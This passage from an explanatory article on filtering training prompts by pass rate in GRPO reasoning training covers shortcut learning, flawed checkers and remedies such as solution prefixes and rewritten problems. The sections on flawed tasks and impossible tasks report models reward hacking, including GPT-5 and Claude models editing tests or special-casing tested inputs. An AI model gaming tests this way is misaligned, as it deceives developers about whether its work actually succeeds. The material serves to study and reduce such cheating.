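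The comparison between hard problems and the full set is more reliable, but the paper gives it in two versions. In one table, the smaller model scores 65.0 percent on MATH-500 and 3.3 percent on AIME 2024 after training on hard problems, against 72.2 and 10.0 percent after training on everything. All five hard-only scores in that table are identical to the untrained model's scores in a more detailed table, which looks like a copying error. The detailed table gives 64.0 and 3.3 percent for hard problems, against 70.0 and 10.0 percent for the full set. Either way, the model ended about where it had started. (Hard problems could still be useful in another form, because training on rewritten versions of them gave better scores.)

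The evidence that hard problems teach shortcuts comes from a second experiment. These averages don't show it, because a model would also learn little if most of its groups contained only wrong answers.

### One problem at a time

The researchers picked ten problems from each level and trained the smaller Qwen model on copies of a single problem, in 30 separate runs. Before training, the model averaged 31.1 percent over the five benchmarks and scored 64.0 percent on MATH-500. After training, the results were:

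| Level of the training problem | Average over the five benchmarks | Lowest MATH-500 score | Highest MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.1 | 65.0 | 68.6 |
| Medium | 35.5 | 64.6 | 72.0 |
| Hard | 32.6 | 48.0 | 71.4 |

Training on any of the easy or medium problems raised the model's MATH-500 score at least slightly. On three of the ten hard problems, the model never earned any reward, and its score changed by about a point at most. On the other seven, the model was solving its training problem at least 98 percent of the time by the end of training. Four of these seven runs raised the MATH-500 score and three lowered it, so developers who watched only the training reward couldn't have told which runs had helped.

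A model can learn a problem it failed eight times in a row if training repeats it often enough. The training batches held 128 prompts, so a batch filled with copies of one problem would produce 1,024 responses per step. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that gives about one success per step, with an advantage of +2.65 in its group of eight. In ordinary training, the same problem would come up once per pass through the data, among thousands of others. The one-problem runs therefore exaggerate the damage that a single bad problem can do, though a training set may contain many such problems.

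The clearest case is a geometry problem with two parallel lines, a 130-degree angle and a right angle. One response that earned the reward contained only the final answer, "\boxed{40}". During training on this problem, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 39.8 to 25.3 percent on AMC, another set of competition problems.

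The researchers call the bare answer a shortcut, but it may not have been a guess, since the model could have subtracted 90 from 130 to get 40 without writing it down. Leaving out the reasoning did no harm until the habit carried over to problems where the model needs to write out its steps. The study's version of GRPO probably made this worse because, like the one Bounhar and colleagues used, it gives each token more weight in a short response.

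Some of the harmful problems weren't really hard. In one, the task is to find how much Henry spent on pills over 14 days. The right answer is $574, but the reference answer is 41, the cost for one day, so a model can earn the reward only by ignoring the 14 days. In another, the model correctly calculated that some eggs cost $18.00, but the reference answer was 18, and the researchers list this format mismatch among the causes of harm. A problem with a wrong reference answer can still get through the filter if the model occasionally makes the matching mistake, and training then reinforces that mistake.

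### Changes inside the model

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers also examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of components called features, using only a few at a time. People then label each feature by the words on which it is most active. The version in this study was also trained so that some features tend to stay steady from one word to the next, because a line of reasoning runs over many words.

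The researchers trained the autoencoder, which had 24,576 features, on one layer of the model that had learned from the full problem set. They then applied it unchanged to the models trained on easy, medium and hard problems. They scored each feature by how much more active it was on words typical of reasoning than on other words, and tracked these scores as training went on.

In the one-problem runs, easy problems strengthened features for giving direct answers. One was active on the equals sign just before a result, and another on "There" in sentences such as "There are 9 such numbers". Medium problems strengthened features for the steps of a solution, such as "Multiplying" and "substituting". Hard problems strengthened features for words like "Therefore", "so" and "is", which appear in any long explanation whether or not it makes sense. The researchers conclude that hard problems teach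 the model to write connective filler that looks like reasoning.

Another part of the same paper describes the effect of hard problems differently. Training on the whole hard set produced 35 features that didn't emerge with the other sets, compared with five for the easy set and four for the medium set. The researchers looked at which words each feature makes the model more likely to write. Several of the 35 favored words such as "implies", "assume" and "maximize", which the researchers call elements of advanced proofs. The two accounts could both be true, since they come from different runs and different ways of labeling features, but readers could cite them for opposite conclusions about whether hard problems teach empty phrases or logic.

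Another weakness of the method is that its score depends on vocabulary, so it can't separate valid reasoning from text that merely uses the same words. An autoencoder trained on one model may also miss features that exist only in another. Filler doesn't explain the geometry run, in which responses became much shorter. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence of harm than the feature labels, although both come from small mathematics models.

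### Flawed tasks inside the band

A pass-rate filter removes broken tasks that no attempt passes, but keeps those the model sometimes passes by exploiting their flaws.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, deliberately created such flaws. In one setting, the checker for mathematics problems accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the right answer. In another, the checker worked correctly, but each question was numbered with its answer. The researchers trained with GRPO until the model earned more reward than a copy trained without the flaw. The model that learned to use the question numbers failed when the researchers removed them or made them misleading.

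Suppose a fifth of a model's wrong answers are divisible by 5, and the checker accepts those answers. A problem the model can't solve then has a pass rate of 0.2, so a filter would keep more groups from it than from a problem the model solves correctly one time in twenty.

Coding tasks can have the same fault. Suppose that no honest solution can pass a task's tests, but the model finds a way around them in 10 percent of its attempts. In groups of 16, the expected push toward cheating is 15 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1, or 1.35. It is this large because no honest attempt succeeds. As the model cheats more often, the task's pass rate rises toward 0.5, where many filters favor it most. An upper cutoff will drop the task only once the model cheats nearly every time.

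Audits of test sets give some idea of how common flawed tasks are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks come from real software projects, so some are too strict and others are vague or misleading.

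A pass-rate filter would tend to remove tasks whose tests are too strict, because those tests reject sound solutions and make the tasks look unsolvable. Tasks whose tests check too little would tend to stay, since incomplete solutions can pass. NeuronFeed reports that human reviewers found tests that check too little in 9.4 percent of tasks, while OpenAI's automated reviewers found them in 4.1 percent.

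NeuronFeed also reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the 80.3 percent figure covers the same tasks as the audit, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some passes may have come from copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

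This evidence comes from a test set. Developers build and check training sets differently, so the share of flawed tasks in training sets could be higher or lower.

### Behavior on impossible tasks

If training rewards cheating on flawed tasks, one would expect models to cheat when a task has no honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any pass means the model cheated, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that treats the tested cases specially.

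GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of software repair tasks from SWE-bench when one test had the wrong expected result, and on 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it cheated on only 2.9 percent.

A cheating rate of 54 percent is also a pass rate of 0.54. If the rate were similar on each task, a filter would treat these impossible tasks as nearly ideal for training. (If the model always cheated on some tasks and never on others, the filter would drop them all.)

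On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions, but only 1 percent of the time when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, the average cheating rate rose from 33 percent with a single submission to 38 percent when models could submit several solutions and see which tests had failed.

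Zhong and colleagues also let models quit by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on those repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Like a reward for saying "I don't know", it gives the model an alternative to failing or cheating.

Newer models still cheat on such tasks. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and All Things How summarizes the one for Claude Opus 4.7. They give these cheating rates on impossible coding problems, in percent:

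| Model | No instruction against cheating | With an instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0 | 12.5 |

Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as its predecessor, but the instruction had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7. All six rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, so each condition may have had as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the gap between 45.0 and 37.5 percent would be only three attempts.

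These tests measure finished models, so they can't show whether a filter, or even flawed training tasks, caused the cheating. To test the effect of flawed tasks, researchers would have to add exploitable tasks to one of two training sets, use the same filter on both, and compare the resulting models on impossible tasks.

### Checking the successes

The most direct way to check for shortcuts is to read the successful responses to problems that the model solves only once or twice. Each problem has few to read, and the fault is often obvious. Anyone who read a rewarded solution to the pill problem would notice that it left out the 14 days.

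Large training sets need an automatic check as well. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a model had settled on its final answer after each step of its reasoning. A model that used a shortcut had usually settled on the answer early and spent the rest of the text justifying it, whereas its confidence grew gradually when it reasoned soundly. The measure ranked a shortcut above a sound response about nine times in ten with the checker that accepted multiples of 5, and about 77 percent of the time on programming questions with a similarly flawed checker. A model may also be confident early because a problem is easy for it, so the measure probably suits rare successes better than common ones.

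Scoring each reasoning step with another model is less promising. Agrawal and colleagues found that such scores separated correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets. On DAPO-MATH, many correct solutions got low scores. A step scorer would therefore be least reliable on the problems where rare successes occur.

Developers can remove guessable problems before training. A model that cannot solve a yes-or-no question still guesses correctly about half the time, so the question's pass rate falls in the middle of almost any filtering band. Beliaev removed such questions. Moonshot AI's test, in which a model guesses eight times without reasoning, also identifies questions with a few more possible answers.

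A third check is to require a second success before keeping a problem. With 16 attempts, the chance of keeping it changes as follows:

| Pass rate | At least one success (percent) | At least two successes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 49 |

If a checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, the rule of dropping problems with a single success removes nearly all the problems the model can't solve that would otherwise pass the filter. Among problems the model legitimately solves one time in twenty, the rule also removes about two-thirds of those the filter would have kept. Developers with enough compute could instead make another 16 attempts at each problem with a single success.

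Requiring a second success doesn't reliably filter out tasks with a flaw that the model can exploit repeatedly. If the model cheats successfully in 10 percent of its attempts, about half of such tasks still pass. Developers have to change these tasks themselves. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance and stopped models from cheating by editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.

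## Using the prompts a filter would drop

In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt if all its attempts get the same reward, but developers can often change the prompt or the sampling so that the rewards differ. If the model never solves a problem, they can give it part of the solution, sample more attempts or pose an easier version. If it nearly always solves a problem, they can start it from one of its own mistakes. These changes also affect which behavior earns the reward.

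### Starting from part of a solution

Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and has it write the rest. The checker scores the final answer, and GRPO updates only the tokens that the model wrote. For the counting problem, a long prefix might stop after subtracting the even numbers and the multiples of 5, so that the model only has to add back the multiples of 10. A longer prefix nearly always makes a problem easier, so developers can set the problem's pass rate by adjusting the prefix's length.

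The method aims for a pass rate of 50 percent:

1. Before training, the model makes four attempts at each of 512 problems with prefixes of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the solution. The length at which about half the attempts succeed becomes the base length.
2. The model then makes four attempts at every problem with the base length. Problems that turn out to be harder get prefixes up to 15 percentage points longer, and easier ones get prefixes up to 15 points shorter.
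3. Every ten training steps, a program compares the recent pass rate with 50 percent and adjusts the base length.
4. During the last fifth of training, a falling cap shortens every prefix to zero, so the model finishes by practicing whole problems.

In step 3, the program draws a straight line through its last two measurements. Suppose the pass rate was 62 percent with a base length of 60 percent, and 56 percent with a base length of 55 percent. Shortening the base length by 5 points lowered the pass rate by 6 points, so the next base length is 50 percent. Without these adjustments, the prefixes would soon make the problems too easy for the improving model.

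Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, with the same training compute for every method. The tests used no prefixes:

| Training method | Score on held-out hard problems (percent) | MATH-500 (percent) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 57.8 | 6,200 |
| GRPO | 30.1 | 63.7 | 7,900 |
| GRPO without the problems it almost never solved | 30.8 | 63.9 | 7,600 |
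| Prefixes of fixed length | 36.2 | 65.4 | 8,000 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2 | 70.1 | 4,400 |

Filtering out the hardest problems raised GRPO's score by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Prefixes also increased the range of problems the model could solve. It solved 32.8 percent of the held-out problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 35.1 percent after GRPO and 56.3 percent after AdaPrefix-GRPO.

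The compute budget excludes the first two steps. They require about 39,000 responses, compared with about 57,000 in the GRPO run, but the model doesn't train on these responses. If the responses were equally long, the two steps would add roughly a sixth to the compute. That is too little to explain the gain, because GRPO was still far behind with about twice the compute.

The larger drawback is the need for reference solutions, which came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so some of the gain may be knowledge from that model. However, fine-tuning on the same solutions before GRPO reached only 33.1 percent on the held-out problems, so having the solutions isn't enough to produce the full gain.

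Training with prefixes rewards the model for finishing solutions that someone else began well. The model gets less practice at choosing an approach, and it practices recovering from a bad start only when it makes the mistake itself. Still, a version without step 4 scored 44.8 percent, so most of what the model learned by finishing solutions carried over to whole problems. Beliaev suggests that the method also favors efficient solutions over long, lucky ones, but hasn't tested this explanation for the shorter responses. Using fixed prefixes didn't shorten responses.

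### Trying again until a proof succeeds

Without a reference solution, developers can sample more attempts. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model that writes mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, so a program can check every step. If every proof in a group fails, the model writes a new group of proofs for the same theorem, up to a limit such as three rounds. Once a group contains a valid proof, the researchers use that group for several updates instead of one.

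Suppose the model can prove a theorem one time in a hundred. A group of eight attempts has an 8 percent chance of containing a valid proof, and three groups together have a 21 percent chance. Only theorems that the model has not yet proved get extra attempts, but a theorem it never proves uses every round of sampling.

The clearest gains were on PutnamBench, a set of 644 theorems from a university mathematics competition:

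| Version | PutnamBench theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 25 |
| GRPO, rewarding only valid proofs | 27 |
| With more attempts at failed theorems | 36 |
| With more attempts and repeated updates | 41 |
| Full method | 46 |

The reported 84 percent improvement compares the full method with the starting model. Compared with GRPO, the improvement is 70 percent. GDEPO also used more compute than GRPO, and very hard theorems made up 30 percent of its training set, against 20 percent of GRPO's. On MiniF2F, an easier set, GDEPO scored 86.2 percent and GRPO scored 84.8 percent.

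Repeated updates reinforce whatever produced the rare success. This is fairly safe in Lean, where the whole proof has to be valid. It is riskier when only the final answer is checked, because the model could train several times on a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

The full method also changes the advantages on theorems with low pass rates. Valid proofs get an advantage between 0 and +1 and invalid ones between −1 and 0, with the exact value set by a secondary score for brevity and lack of repetition. If every round fails, the proof with the best secondary score gets 0 and the worst gets −1. The model then learns to write shorter failed proofs, much as it would with a length penalty on wrong answers. A valid proof can get an advantage of 0 if it has the lowest secondary score in its group, which could happen on theorems that need long proofs.

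### Asking an easier question

Rewriting a problem requires neither a full solution nor more attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* rewrote MATH problems that the model had failed eight times in a row. Each rewrite replaced a number in the question with an unknown, z, supplied the original answer and asked for z. Each replaced number produced two questions with different wording.

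The counting problem contains three numbers, so it would produce six questions. One might be "The number of positive integers below z that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5 is 400. What is z?" The expected answer is 1,000, but 1,001 is also correct, and the checker would reject it. Developers should therefore check whether rewritten questions have more than one correct answer.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the results in percent were:

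| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 3.3 | 65.0 | 30.9 |
| Rewritten hard problems | 13.3 | 68.4 | 36.9 |
| Full original set | 10.0 | 72.2 | 36.7 |

The AIME score rose from only one problem to four out of 30, so the average is better evidence. Training on the rewritten problems worked about as well as training on the full set, although the model had failed all the originals. But rewriting also produced more questions than the original set of failed problems, and the researchers didn't test how much this contributed to the gain. The rewritten questions reward working out a missing condition from a known result, which isn't the same as finding the result.

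On Prakash and Buvanesh's unsolved task, a graph search, rewards for partial progress, more precise credit for individual steps and incentives for varied responses all failed. They succeeded when they added all their easier versions of the task, but not when they added only very easy ones. Developers who try this need to exempt the hard task from offline filtering.

### Starting from the model's own mistakes

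A model that solves a problem 95 percent of the time fails, on average, less than once in a group of 16 responses. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made these failures more common by starting the model partway through a wrong response.

Researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times. It solved 2,147 of them between 121 and 127 times. For each of these, the researchers took one wrong response and cut it at nine points, from 10 to 90 percent of its length. They sampled 32 continuations from each cut and kept the partial response from which about half the continuations were correct. They then trained the model to continue from these partial responses. Another 2,455 problems could not be used because the model had solved them in all 128 attempts,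 so there was no wrong response to cut.

| Training problems | Average over five benchmarks (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| All of MATH | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 problems, unchanged | 40.7 |
| The 2,147 problems with wrong beginnings | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems with pass rates near 0.5 | 44.0 |
| The 2,898 MATH problems solved at most 120 times | 41.7 |
| Those 2,898 plus the 2,147 with wrong beginnings | 42.3 |

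Wrong beginnings were about as useful as new problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers raised the token limit for the new problems from 8,000 to 12,000, the score for those problems rose to 44.4 percent. The last row is a reason not to simply mix the recovered problems with the rest. The researchers suggest that the model soon mastered many of the other problems, which then diluted the training signal.

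To test recovery from errors, Kim and colleagues used 131 MATH-500 problems that every model solved only some of the time. They gave each model the first 30 percent of one of its own wrong responses. The starting model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points, from 50.3 to 38.3 percent. After training on wrong beginnings, the drop was 6.5 points, from 53.4 to 46.9 percent. Training on the new medium problems increased the drop to 16.9 points, so higher accuracy alone doesn't make a model better at recovering.

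However, each model started from the beginnings of its own incorrect responses. If the trained model's errors tend to come later in a response, the first 30 percent would do less harm. Giving all the models the same wrong beginnings would be a fairer test.

The training also made the model worse at building on correct work. When given the first 30 percent of a correct response, it reached 65.5 percent accuracy, compared with 70.3 percent for the starting model. Like Re², this method rewards the model for abandoning bad reasoning, and both methods may also lead it to abandon good reasoning. Training on a mixture of correct and incorrect beginnings might reduce this effect, but the researchers didn't try it.

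Finding the rare failures took 3.3 billion tokens, and choosing where to cut them took another 1.9 billion. The researchers calculate that stopping at the first failure, and making all 128 attempts only when necessary, would reduce the 3.3 billion to 0.64 billion. Cutting every wrong response in half would save the other 1.9 billion, and the model trained that way still scored 44.3 percent. The beginnings of the wrong responses also go out of date as the model improves. Further training on the original set didn't raise the score above 44.5 percent, but training on a new set from the improved model raised it to 45.0 percent.

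### A signal without a difference in reward

Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and get a training signal in another way. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt based on its past results, so that the responses vary more. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same responses but changes the advantages in zero-variance groups using entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was when it chose each token.

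If every response to a prompt is correct, each token gets a positive advantage, which is larger where the model was less certain. If every response is wrong, each token gets a negative advantage, which is closer to zero where the model was less certain. Groups with mixed rewards use ordinary GRPO.

When all the model's answers to a prompt are wrong, the method therefore penalizes confident steps most, whether or not they caused the failure. But entropy depends on the text before a token, not on the token the model chooses, so every possible next token gets about the same penalty. As with other equal penalties on such prompts, the effects roughly cancel out, and the method probably adds mostly noise.

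The signal is more useful on a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time. Many of its groups will contain only wrong answers by chance, and making those failures less likely makes the rare successes more likely. The method therefore probably helps mainly with problems that the model can sometimes solve, although this is an inference from the mathematics.

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Their method, which needs no additional responses, scored up to 8.6 points higher than GRPO and also did better than methods that filter out zero-variance groups. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the method to a version of GRPO that already replays past prompts raised two small Qwen3.5 models' scores on text, image and video tests by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The two studies used different models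 and baselines, so both results can be right, but developers can't assume they will gain 8 points.

The sample-difficulty study ranks the responses in a zero-variance group by how active the model's reasoning-related features are. When every response is wrong, this rewards the one that most resembles reasoning, so a model could increase its reward by writing "therefore" more often. The method scored 38.4 percent on average, against 36.7 percent for ordinary training on the full set. Two additional AIME problems account for most of the difference. The method also changed the weights of individual tokens, which may have contributed to the gain.

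A stronger model can supply the correct solutions that these signals lack. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) studies training in which a teacher model scores each token that a student model writes. On problems where every response is wrong, the student gets mostly penalties and little guidance toward a solution. The researchers therefore also train the student to imitate correct solutions written by the teacher, which works only if the teacher can solve the problem.

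### Testing a filter during training

Developers don't have to choose one of these methods before training. They can first find out what their filter is doing to the model:

1. Save every dropped prompt with its number of successes and attempts, the model version, the token limit and the temperature. Keep the responses too, because rare failures can serve as wrong beginnings and rare successes may reveal shortcuts.
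2. Retry a sample of the never-solved prompts with a higher token limit, and check their reference answers. Put unanswerable questions in a separate group.
3. Hold out about 200 prompts from each group (never solved, sometimes solved, always solved and unanswerable) as a fixed test set. Have the starting model attempt them again to get a fair baseline.
4. Test the model on these prompts at several checkpoints, including an early one, because habits can change as quickly as in the run on the geometry problem.
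5. Change one cut-off at a time, starting from the same checkpoint. Keep the token limit, the reward and the number of useful groups per update the same, and repeat each run if possible.

With 200 problems and one attempt at each, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Several attempts per problem make comparisons between scores more precise, but small differences may still be due to chance.

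The held-out prompts can also show which habit has changed. No experiment has tested all the remedies below, so they are first things to try:

| Symptom | Check first | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to easy questions | Whether the extra tokens come after the answer, and whether the training formula favors length | Raise the upper cut-off to bring back moderately easy problems that the model still sometimes fails |
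| Early stopping on hard problems | Whether forced continuations succeed, and whether many training responses reached the token limit | Retest never-solved problems with a higher limit and return those that now produce mixed rewards |
| Failure to recover after an early mistake | Accuracy when the model continues from a fixed set of wrong beginnings | Add wrong beginnings from nearly always-solved problems, with some correct ones as a control |
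| No abstention | Whether "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer, and whether the filter drops groups without a correct answer | Add unanswerable prompts that reward abstention, and exempt them from the lower cut-off |
| Bare answers without reasoning | The successful responses to problems with only one or two successes | Remove guessable problems and wrong reference answers, and add problems of medium difficulty |
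| No progress on never-solved problems | Whether the problems are sound and a stronger model can solve them | Use solution prefixes if reference solutions exist, or add easier versions if they don't |
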